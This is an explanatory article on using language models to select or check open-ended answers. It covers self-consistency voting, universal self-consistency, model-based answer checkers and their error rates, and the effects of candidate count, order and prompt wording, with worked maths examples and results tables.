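# Using a Language Model to Judge Open-Ended Answers: Universal Self-Consistency and Model-Based Answer Checking

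## Why open-ended answers are hard to score

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers need a way to score its answers if they want to measure how often it is right, or to keep one of several replies to the same question. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a short script can compare one letter with another. A maths solution in prose, a summary or a computer program is harder to score because there are many ways to write a correct one. For answers like these, many developers use a language model to pick one answer out of several or to decide whether a given answer is right.

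If you toss two fair coins, the probability that they show the same face is 1/2, because two of the four equally likely outcomes match. A model asked for this probability might write "1/2", "0.5", "one half", or "the coins match in 2 of the 4 cases, which is 50%". If the reference answer (the answer the dataset records as correct) is the string "1/2", a program that compares characters marks the first version right and the other three wrong.

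Real marking programs do more than that. Most of them find the final answer in the response, convert it to a standard form and then compare it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at all three steps. The company ran a public ranking of open models, and its old marking program required every response to end in one fixed sentence, so models that put the answer in a box, as is common in maths typesetting, got no credit. The conversion step failed on "100%", and the comparison step treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. When Hugging Face re-marked all 3,751 submitted models with a better program, the average score on 1,324 hard maths problems rose by 4.66 points, and scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled.

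Better rules still leave a gap, mostly on one side. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based programs. An answer that passed was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the programs threw out 14% of the right answers. Rules of this kind struggle with pairs such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The losses were larger for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to parse. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, went through 226,000 responses that one such program had rejected, and found that 38.5% of them were right. (Two language models had to agree before a response counted as right. A hand check of 200 such cases turned up one mistake.)

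In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four marking programs without using an answering model. Xin rewrote known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, and the programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Many of the rejections had nothing to do with mathematics, and a full stop or a line break after the answer was often enough to cause one. One program also accepted wrong answers because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000.

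### Sampling and voting

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers, called candidates, when asked the same question several times. If the prompt also asks the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer, a technique called "chain of thought", candidates may reach the same result through different reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several candidates, ignores their reasoning and returns the most common final answer. For final answers a₁ to aₘ, it returns the value a with the largest count Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ equals a and 0 otherwise.

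Suppose five candidate answers to the coin question end in 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. (Counting two heads but forgetting two tails gives 1/4.) Three agree on 1/2, so the vote returns 1/2.

Self-consistency relies on the assumption that correct reasoning leads to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. In 2022, voting over 40 answers instead of taking a single one raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Newer models have less to gain because a single answer is already right more often. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports gains that level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts.

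Voting has the same weakness as marking because it also has to decide which answers are equal. If the five candidates write "1/2", "0.5", "one half", "1/4" and "1/4", three of the five are still right. But counting identical strings gives two votes to "1/4" and one to each of the others, so the vote returns the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by prompting for a fixed closing phrase and extracting whatever followed it. They acknowledged that the method needs final answers from a fixed set. A better extraction program would solve the problem with the coin question, but it would do little for lists, summaries or code. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, give the example of a question that asks for a list of names, where no two responses gave the same list. Each response then gets one vote, so voting does no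 better than picking at random. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, describe the same problem for code and summaries, where two outputs can mean the same thing but share hardly a line. Chen and colleagues proposed universal self-consistency as a remedy, which shows all the candidates to a language model and asks which one is most consistent with the rest.

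### Agreement is evidence of correctness, not the same thing

Even if a program could recognise equal answers perfectly, the vote would still return the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a question has two options and each sample is independently right 60% of the time. A vote over five samples is then right about 68% of the time, and more samples push this towards 100%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the figure drops to about 32%, and more samples push it towards zero.

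Voting often lowers accuracy on hard questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for two families of small models, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of these questions. One of the families was close to guessing even before voting, so this setting is about as unfavourable to voting as any.

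In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) also directly tested the guess that mistakes scatter, by measuring how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. The tests used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase on the same weights. For the smaller model on a standard set of 500 maths problems, the figure rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it, and it rose in all ten comparisons that Althoubi made. This is bad for voting, because a wrong answer is more likely to win when errors concentrate on it. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, where a vote can pick a wrong answer, shrank by a factor of 2.7, which roughly cancelled the effect of the more concentrated errors.

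Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models in the gpt-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement among the samples was some evidence that the majority answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.20 and 0.59 across all twelve comparisons, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. But the largest model gave the most uniform answers without being more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

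The samples came from students on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts, which could have affected the result. Ding re-ran 48 of the questions with a single prompt and again found more agreement at equal accuracy. The models are now old, so the 48% should not be assumed to hold for current ones. A rule that accepts any answer with high agreement still needs testing on the model and questions it will be used with.

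### Three jobs that share a name

The literature uses "verifier", "judge" and "critic" loosely for jobs that take different inputs and fail in different ways. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, separates a critic that gives a verdict on one candidate from a critic that chooses among several. A critic that rewrites the answer does a third job, since it can produce an answer that was not among the samples. Critics that give verdicts also differ in whether they have a reference answer.

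A selector takes a question and several candidate answers and returns one of the candidates. It may be a simple rule, such as majority vote, or a language model. Its choice is only meant to be the best or most typical of the set, so if every candidate is wrong, the result is wrong too. A selector can also do worse than keeping the first sample, by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. When Hu had a language model choose among five candidate programs in 2,888 cases, the model replaced a failing first program with a working one 199 times and a working one with a failing one 98 times.

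**Comparing with a reference answer.** Here a checker, a model that decides whether an answer is right, receives the question, the reference answer and one candidate answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. Xu and colleagues write this as a function ψ(x, y, y_ref), which equals 1 if answer y is equivalent to the reference y_ref given question x, and 0 otherwise. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third output, "invalid", for cases such as truncated or repetitive responses and refusals.

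Not having to solve the problem makes the checker's job much easier, but the checker depends entirely on the reference answer. If the reference is wrong, even a perfect equivalence check gives wrong marks. Equivalence may also be the wrong test. If the question is "simplify 12/36", the answer "12/36" equals the reference 1/3 but deserves no credit. Liu and colleagues found that checkers repeatedly make mistakes on simplification problems. Comparing final answers also doesn't test the reasoning. Someone who argues that the coins match half the time because a coin lands heads half the time has the right number but no valid argument. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents this mismatch between answer and reasoning in olympiad mathematics.

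When there is no reference answer, the checker must judge whether a solution is correct from the question and the solution alone. This may be the only option for a new question with no recorded answer, and a proof has no short final answer to compare. The checker may miss a mistake in a fluent solution, but it may also be too strict and reject a valid one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test set for mathematical proofs, includes a valid stability argument that a checker rejected for leaving out a routine derivation. In another case, the checker rejected a proof because its construction used closed intervals instead of open ones, although either works.

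How well a checker works can also depend on which model it checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a checker without references that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Counting the mistakes

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it marks right, which statisticians call the false positive rate. Its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it marks wrong, or the false negative rate. The invented table below has five candidate answers to the coin question and five to a second question, which asks for the probability that two fair dice sum to 7. The right answer to the second question is 1/6. A tempting wrong answer is 1/11, which comes from treating the eleven possible sums as equally likely.

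| No. | Question | Final answer | In truth | Checker's mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coins | 1/2 | right | right | correct |
| 2 | Coins | 0.5 | right | right | correct |
| 3 | Coins | one half | right | wrong | false rejection |
| 4 | Coins | 1/4 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 5 | Coins | 1/4 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 6 | Dice | 1/11 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 7 | Dice | 1/11 | wrong | wrong | correct |
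| 8 | Dice | 1/11 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 9 | Dice | 1/12 | wrong | right | false acceptance |
| 10 | Dice | 1/6 | right | right | correct |

The checker accepts one of the six wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate is 1/6, or about 17%. It rejects one of the four right answers, so its false rejection rate is 1/4, or 25%. In total it accepts four of the ten answers, the same number that are right, so the overall score is correct even though two of the verdicts are wrong.

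The balance between the two errors varies a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based program that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones on the 500 maths problems that Althoubi also used. A language model on the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their survey finds that model-based checkers lean towards accepting, but there are exceptions, including one that rejected 39.2% of right answers and had a false acceptance rate of only 2.0%.

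A selector can only be as good as its candidates, so it should be compared with oracle selection, an ideal selector that picks a right candidate whenever there is one. In the table, oracle selection gets both questions right. A vote that recognises equal answers gets the coins question right but the dice question wrong, because the wrong answer, 1/11, has three votes. A vote over raw strings gets both wrong. Nobody can deploy an oracle, because it would have to know the answers already, but its accuracy is an upper bound for every selector that works from the same candidates.

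If one sample is right with probability q, then at least one of k independent samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which bounds the accuracy of any method that selects among them. With q = 0.2 and k = 5, this is about 67%. With q = 0, it is zero for any k. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) averages this probability over questions and compares it with the accuracy of a single sample. The difference is how much accuracy perfect selection could add.

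Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much a better way of choosing among sampled answers could improve on a majority vote. They gave 150 competition-maths questions to three open models and took 16 samples per question. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would leave more than half of the vote's errors uncorrected.

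How much selection can improve on the first answer also depends on the task. In Hu's programming test, the first of five candidates passed 72.33% of the time, and an oracle that picked a passing candidate whenever there was one would have reached 84.07%. On GPQA Diamond, the oracle would have gained only 3.03 points over the first candidate, because all five candidates gave the same answer in 87.54% of cases.

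## Selecting an answer with universal self-consistency

In universal self-consistency (USC), which Chen and colleagues developed at Google, the same model generates the candidate answers and selects one of them. USC needs no training or reference answer.

### The procedure

1. Sample several candidates for the same question. Chen and colleagues used eight in most of their tests. The sampling has to involve some randomness, because otherwise the candidates would all be the same.
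2. Number the candidates, starting from 0, and join them into one prompt below a line that repeats the question.
3. Add an instruction. The wording in the paper is "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." A last line tells the model to begin its reply with "The most consistent response is Response X".
4. Read the number from the reply and return that candidate unchanged.
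5. If the reply contains no usable number, return a default candidate.

The paper gives no rule for the last step, reading the model's choice from its reply, so later researchers made their own. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, take the first whole number in the reply, and return the first sample if they cannot read one. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, return the first candidate with a readable answer whenever the model fails to choose one. These rules can change a score. A program that looks for the first whole number will take 8 as the choice if the reply begins "Of the 8 responses". A default candidate is no better than a single sample, so whenever a reply is unreadable, the other seven samples add nothing. Anyone who reports a USC score should therefore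 also report how many replies were unreadable.

The model only has to find the response that best represents the group, and the prompt does not require it to judge which one is correct. Because the same model wrote every candidate, a preference for its own writing gives none of them an obvious advantage.

### A worked example

One prompt in the paper is the question of how many three-digit numbers of the form "ab5", where a and b are unknown digits, are divisible by 3.

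A number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so a + b + 5 must be a multiple of 3. The possible values of a + b are therefore 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. Since a runs from 1 to 9 and b from 0 to 9, these sums arise in 1, 4, 7, 9, 6 and 3 ways, for a total of 30.

The paper prints three of the candidates:

- Response 0 answers 30. It has the right tally but lists the digit pairs for only one of the six sums. It also contains a slip, since it gives 21 as the largest possible digit sum, although the digits of 995 add up to 23. The slip does no harm, because 21 is the largest sum that is a multiple of 3.
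- Response 1 answers 32. It forgets the final 5 and requires a + b alone to be a multiple of 3. It then counts pairs such as 4 + 11 and 8 + 10, which are not pairs of digits, arrives at 16 and doubles it.
- Response 2 answers 30 and lists all 30 pairs.

A simple marking program might take the last number in each response as its answer. Here it would extract 3, 32 and 30, and the vote would be a three-way tie. The 3 comes from a general remark about divisibility by 3 at the end of Response 0. A language model that reads the responses can identify 30 as the final answer in two of them.

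Responses 0 and 2 represent the consensus equally well. The plain vote in the paper breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered response, so it would return Response 0. USC may return either. Response 2 is more useful for following the solution, but the prompt doesn't include clarity as a criterion.

The example also shows how a consensus can include bad reasoning. Suppose another candidate makes the same first mistake as Response 1 but then counts carefully. For each of the ten values of b, exactly three of the nine values of a make a + b divisible by 3, so the count is again 10 × 3 = 30, the right number, even though the solution ignores the 5. Both USC and the plain vote would count this solution towards the majority, and either could return it as the final answer.

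### What "most consistent" means for answers that never match

Chen and colleagues give an example of a question answered with a list, about where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. The first candidate answer lists Japan, China and the United Kingdom, the second lists Japan, China and India, and the third lists Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India. They report that the model chose the answer whose countries appeared most often across all the candidates.

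You can extend a plain vote to free text by replacing its test for equal answers with a similarity measure s. You then choose the candidate i with the largest Σⱼ s(yᵢ, yⱼ), where yᵢ is the whole text of candidate i. Earlier researchers measured similarity by counting shared word sequences. USC has no explicit s and relies on the model to judge similarity.

This makes USC flexible but leaves the criterion vague. If we consider only the three coffee lists, Japan and China appear in all three, India in two, and the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia in one each. If we score each list by adding up the counts of its countries, the third list wins with 9 points, against 8 for the second and 7 for the first. If we divide each score by the number of countries in the list, the second wins with 2.7, against 2.3 for each of the others. Both are reasonable readings of "most consistent", and the prompt does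 not specify which to use.

### Results on the models of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested USC with Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Both models are several generations old, so the gaps between methods matter more than the scores. In the table, "greedy" is a single answer generated with randomness switched off, and "random" is one of the eight candidates picked at random. The last column is the share of the gap between random and oracle selection that USC closed, calculated as (USC − random) / (oracle − random).

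| Test | Model | Greedy | Random | Plain vote | USC | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 55% |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 32% |
| BIRD-SQL | gpt-3.5-turbo | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 | 32% |
| ARCADE | gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 24% |
| GovReport | PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | 38.5 | n/a | 40.2 | 46.1 | 22% |
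| SummScreen | PaLM 2-L | 30.6 | 30.2 | n/a | 31.7 | 36.9 | 22% |
| TruthfulQA | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | n/a | 67.7 | 93.8 | 16% |
| TruthfulQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 79.8 | 80.6 | n/a | 82.5 | 94.9 | 13% |

MATH, which consists of problems from high-school competitions, is much harder than GSM8K. On both benchmarks, USC scored within one point of the plain vote, without the program that the plain vote uses to extract final answers. With gpt-3.5-turbo, USC scored 77.8 against 78.5 on GSM8K and 38.1 against 38.0 on MATH. The fairest measure of what USC adds is its gain over a greedy answer, which is what most people would use if they took only one sample. With PaLM 2-L, that gain was 4.5 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MATH.

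The task in BIRD-SQL is to write database queries, and in ARCADE it is to write Python code for data-science notebooks. Chen and colleagues compared USC on these benchmarks with a vote based on program outputs rather than a plain vote. This method ran every program, grouped those with the same output and picked one from the largest group. USC did as well without running any programs, which is useful when running unknown code is slow or unsafe. But the researchers first removed programs with invalid syntax for both methods, so the language model did not have to spot them.

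The evidence for summaries is weaker. GovReport consists of government reports of about 7,900 words, and SummScreen of transcripts of television episodes. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. USC scored 1.4 points higher than greedy answers on GovReport and 1.1 points higher on SummScreen. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, it gained 0.1 points on GovReport and lost 0.4 on SummScreen. Neither measure checks whether a summary is factually right. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2024) also did not find the same gain on GovReport, and reports that USC lowered GPT-4o's ROUGE score there by 2.2 points.

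TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Language models also graded these answers. The benchmark's two graders are versions of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, one to judge truthfulness and the other to judge informativeness. The table gives the truthfulness scores. Compared with greedy answers, USC raised the share of answers judged truthful by 5.6 points with PaLM 2-L and by 2.7 points, or about 22 answers, with gpt-3.5-turbo. The graders match human ratings 90–95% of the time, so they would misjudge about 41 to 82 of the 817 answers. If these errors affect all the methods equally, the comparison still holds. But a selector that favours typical answers could also favour the kinds of answers the graders wrongly approve, and Chen and colleagues did not test for this.

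### Order, number and criterion

Language models that compare several texts are often biased towards certain positions in the prompt. To test for this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the candidates into five random orders and repeated the selection with PaLM 2-L. Accuracy was 89.7% on GSM8K (standard deviation 0.3 points), 37.3% on MATH (0.2) and 68.3% on TruthfulQA (0.6). They concluded that candidate order has little effect.

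The averages are stable, but they are weak evidence that the model chooses the same answer whatever the order of the candidates. If five of the eight candidates are correct, the model could choose a different one of the five in every order without changing the accuracy. This hardly matters for maths, but it would for summaries or advice, where two acceptable answers may differ in content and a user might expect the same one each time.

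Results on TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but results on SummScreen stopped improving after five, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number rose from eight to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the models handle long prompts poorly and count imperfectly, and they recommend about eight candidates as a compromise. Newer models may differ, since Ontalvilla and colleagues found a small further gain on maths between eight and 16 candidates.

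The choice of criterion had a larger effect on summaries than either of these. When the prompt asked for the "most detailed" response instead of the most consistent one, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on GovReport and from 31.7 to 33.0 on SummScreen. On both benchmarks, this gain was larger than USC's original gain over a greedy answer, so agreement with the other candidates was not the best criterion for summaries. Part of the gain may come from how ROUGE-1 is calculated, since a detailed summary contains more words that can match the reference. BERTScore rose by 0.4 points on GovReport and did not change on SummScreen.

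### Is agreement easier to judge than correctness?

USC relies on a model to judge which of its own answers is most consistent with the others, and Chen and colleagues argue that consistency is easier to judge than correctness. Several studies had already found that language models are poor at judging whether reasoning is correct, which was good reason to doubt that USC would work. A reader can decide whether 30 is the most common answer to the "ab5" question by finding the conclusion of each response in the prompt and counting, but would have to solve the problem or check a solution line by line to decide whether 30 is right.

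They compared the choices of USC with those of the plain vote on the two maths benchmarks. In many of the cases where the choices differed, several answers were tied for the most votes and each method picked a different one. The share of matching choices was always higher than the accuracy on the benchmark, and they take this as a sign that the model is better at judging consistency than correctness. The share fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16.

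A high match rate can come from candidates that mostly agree rather than from a good selector. If seven of eight candidates agree, a random pick matches the majority seven times out of eight, whether or not the majority is right. Measuring what the selector contributes requires comparing it with a random pick.

Oh and Lee (2025) made this comparison with newer models and ten candidates per question in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. The table shows their results on MATH as percentages. The first two columns of figures show how often the chosen candidate had the most common answer, and the other three show accuracy.

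| Model | In majority: random | In majority: USC | Accuracy: one sample | Accuracy: USC | Accuracy: plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2 | 72.2 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 91.1 | 65.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 |

A random pick from the smallest Llama model's candidates had the majority answer 64.2% of the time, although only 39.4% of single answers were right. So even a random pick would pass the test that Chen and colleagues set. USC did modestly better than random with all three models. It closed 22% of the gap between random and perfect selection with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 45% with the 70-billion-parameter model. USC was almost as accurate as the plain vote with the larger model, but nearly eight points less accurate with the smaller one.

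The results for longer answers are mixed. On questions from TruthfulQA, the larger Llama model's choice belonged to the majority 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a random pick. On a set of programming problems, it did slightly worse than random, at 75.6% compared with 76.8%. Oh and Lee used GPT-4.1 to identify the most common response for these longer answers, so the figures include any mistakes it made.

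Their prompt may also have put USC at a disadvantage. They asked for the most consistent "and plausible" response, which could have led the model to judge correctness as well, and a model that rejects an implausible majority will score worse on agreement. But Kang and colleagues stayed closer to the original wording and found a similar weakness in the same small Llama model. With eight candidates, USC scored 87.3% on GSM8K against 89.4% for the plain vote, and 54.7% on MATH against 58.6%. Ahmed and Elafifi tested a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. In their main run, USC never did better in maths than a single sample, and with 16 candidates it did 12 points worse. They used only 50 problems, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

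These results support the argument for using capable models. A small model often fails to find the majority answer, even though the task requires no mathematics beyond counting. To judge agreement among eight long solutions, a model has to find each one's conclusion, recognise which conclusions are equal and keep count, and it can make a mistake at any step.

### What the easier criterion leaves behind

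Even a model that judged agreement perfectly would miss many correct answers. On MATH, at least one of PaLM 2-L's eight candidates was correct for 57.2% of the problems. USC selected a correct candidate for 37.4% of all problems, or about 65% of those that had one. A random pick would have been correct on 49% of those problems, and the plain vote on 66%.

These figures show two kinds of loss. If the answer extraction works, a perfect judge of agreement returns the same answer as the plain vote, so the 0.5-point difference between the vote and USC is the net loss from imperfect judging. It is a net loss because USC was sometimes right where the vote was wrong. The 19.3-point difference between the vote and the oracle comes from problems where a correct answer was among the candidates but the vote did not choose it, nearly always because a wrong answer was at least as common. On GSM8K, the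 two losses were 0.2 and 5.8 points.

So with PaLM 2-L, counting the answers more accurately would have gained almost nothing. To recover the larger loss, a selector has to pick a correct answer that only a minority of responses give, which requires judging correctness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most consistent response is not always the best one, and they suggest task-specific criteria to close the gap.

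USC closed the largest share of the gap on grade-school maths and the smallest on TruthfulQA. Some of this difference probably comes from the scoring. On TruthfulQA the oracle succeeds if the grading model accepts any one of eight answers, so false answers accepted by mistake inflate its score. The true ceiling is likely lower than 93.8%, which would make USC's share of the gap larger.

Another problem with open-ended questions is that the candidates may barely differ. Ahmed and Elafifi used a program to group a small Qwen model's answers by meaning. For 73 of 120 open-ended prompts, at least 95% of the answers fell into a single group. When they asked "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened the same way and varied only in the factors they listed. USC's largest gain on such prompts was about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The program may have understated the variety, because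 it treats answers with the same template as similar even if their content differs. But if the candidates are near copies, it makes little difference which one a selector returns.

### Cost, context length and confidence

USC needs one more call to the model than a plain vote does. The reply is short because it only has to name a number, but the model must read all the candidates again. With ten candidates, Oh and Lee found that USC took 7% to 18% more time and 8% to 20% more memory than generating the candidates alone, depending on the model. Most of the time and memory is therefore used to generate the candidates, which a plain vote also requires. Chen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the selection to reduce the computation the extra call needs. The results for small Llama and Qwen models make this risky unless someone first tests how well the smaller model selects.

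All the candidates must also fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. A plain vote has no such limit because it only compares final answers. Kang and colleagues left out some USC results for larger numbers of candidates because more than 20% of the prompts were too long. Ahmed and Elafifi instead cut every candidate to a fixed length. Cutting could remove the final answer from a long solution, but their results did not change when they repeated the test with complete candidates. Context windows have grown since 2023, but models that reason at length also write much longer answers.

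The third limitation is that USC gives no measure of confidence. A plain vote shows whether the winning answer had eight votes out of eight or only three, and a developer can use this to send doubtful cases to a person. Chen and colleagues suggest having the model group the candidates or compare them in pairs to recover something like a vote count, but they left this for future work. When a program can reliably extract the final answers, the plain vote is therefore the better choice, since it takes less computation, is at least about as accurate and shows how the votes were split.

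## Choosing the number of samples, their order and the selection method

Chen and colleagues recommended about eight candidates for USC and found that the candidates' order hardly affected accuracy. Other researchers have since repeated the tests of number and order with newer models. Several have also proposed selectors that don't put all the candidates into one prompt, which removes the problem of order.

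### How many candidates to sample

Ontalvilla and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 1 to 256. They generated a pool of 512 answers for each question, drew candidates from it at random and averaged the results of 50 draws. They compared USC with a method that groups candidates by similarity and picks one from the largest group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, and on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. Both models have 8 billion parameters. A dash means the candidates no longer fit in the context window.

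| Test and model | Method | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama | USC | 66.0 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 |
| HumanEval, Llama | Grouping | 66.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | USC | 83.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 84.0 | – |
| HumanEval, Qwen | Grouping | 83.5 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
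| MATH-500, Llama | USC | 52.8 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 60.0 | – | – | – |
| MATH-500, Llama | Grouping | 52.8 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

With Llama on HumanEval, USC scored highest with eight candidates. With 128, it scored about two and a half points lower, a difference of only four problems out of 164. That was still better than a single sample, but 128 candidates cost 16 times as much to generate as eight. On news summaries, USC with Llama did worse than a single sample at every number of candidates. With eight, its ROUGE-1 score was 28.4, compared with 29.2 for a single sample.

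As the number of candidates grew, grouping kept improving for longer than USC did, but it was not better at every number. On HumanEval with Llama, grouping needed 64 candidates to match USC with eight. With Qwen, it was ahead from four candidates onwards.

If a program can extract the final answers, a plain vote makes better use of extra samples than USC. With 16 Llama candidates on MATH-500, the vote scored 67.3% and USC scored 60.0%. With 256 candidates, the vote reached 71.9%. Chen and colleagues blamed USC's losses at higher sample counts on the model's difficulty with long prompts, and a vote doesn't need a model to read one.

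Finding the useful number of samples for a particular task takes little compute. A developer can generate one large pool of answers to questions whose correct answers are known, then run the selector on random subsets of 4, 8 and 16. Only the selection calls have to be repeated, because every subset comes from the same pool.

### The order of the candidates

*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports which position in the prompt the selector chose. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidates for each question, and Llama 3.1 8B selected one using a USC prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions for which Llama chose each position.

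| Test | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | No readable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 77.0 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 21.7 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| MuSR (allocating people to teams) | 34.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 42.8 |

The selector chose the first candidate on 90.2% of MATH-500 problems, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the other four. If all five reach the same answer, the first represents the consensus as well as any other. When the samples mostly agree, a plain vote that returns the lowest-numbered member of the winning group would also return the first candidate most of the time. The selector was right on 77.8% of the problems, which is better than a random pick (75.2%) but worse than oracle selection (85.8%).

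The result was worse on team allocation, where more than 40% of the replies contained no usable choice and accuracy was 74.4%, below the 77.0% of a random pick. When Lee and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, every reply contained a usable choice and accuracy rose to 76.4%, still no better than random.

They then shuffled the candidates twice and repeated the selection. Average accuracy over seven tests was 62.1% in the original order and 61.5% and 61.6% in the shuffled orders. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond changed more, from 46.0% to 41.9% and 45.0%, although the largest change amounts to only eight questions.

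Average accuracy can stay steady across shuffles, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test, even if the selector's individual choices change. A selector that always returned the first candidate would have nearly the same accuracy in every order, because each shuffle puts a random candidate first. But with five candidates, two random orders put the same one first only 20% of the time, so this selector would return a different text for 80% of the questions.

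A more direct test is to give the selector the same candidates in two orders and count how often it returns the same text, or the same final answer if the answers are short. Shuffling once stops any position from having a systematic advantage, but it leaves the choice just as arbitrary. Selecting in several orders and returning the candidate chosen most often is better, though it requires one call per order. The spread of the choices also gives a rough measure of confidence, which a single USC call doesn't provide.

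Rewriting the prompt may only move the bias to a different position. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of ten-option questions, the same selector chose the last candidate 15.5% of the time with the USC prompt and 48.3% of the time with a prompt that asked it to judge the answers and included worked examples.

### Questions about long documents

Sampling and selecting may not help when the question comes with a long text. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* covers eight models and seven summarization and question-answering datasets, whose average input lengths range from 3,600 to 18,400 words. In 53 of the 56 model-dataset pairs, choosing among eight samples gave no statistically significant improvement over one greedy answer. The exceptions were GPT-4o on questions about research papers and two smaller models on questions that combine several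 documents, with gains of 2.8 to 4.6 points.

This is weaker evidence against USC than it seems. The study uses the name USC, but for six of the seven datasets GPT-4o picked the response with the highest quality by criteria written for each task, and for the seventh a majority vote chose the response. The 56 pairs therefore mix two selection methods, and neither uses the original USC prompt. The study also compared the selected responses with a greedy answer, although the candidates came from fairly random sampling. If that randomness made each candidate worse, some of the loss comes from sampling rather than selection. Including a random pick from the same candidates would have separated the two effects.

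The size of the harm also depends on the measure. On the three summary datasets, ROUGE fell significantly in 19 of 24 pairs, but GPT-4o's ratings of the summaries fell significantly in only five.

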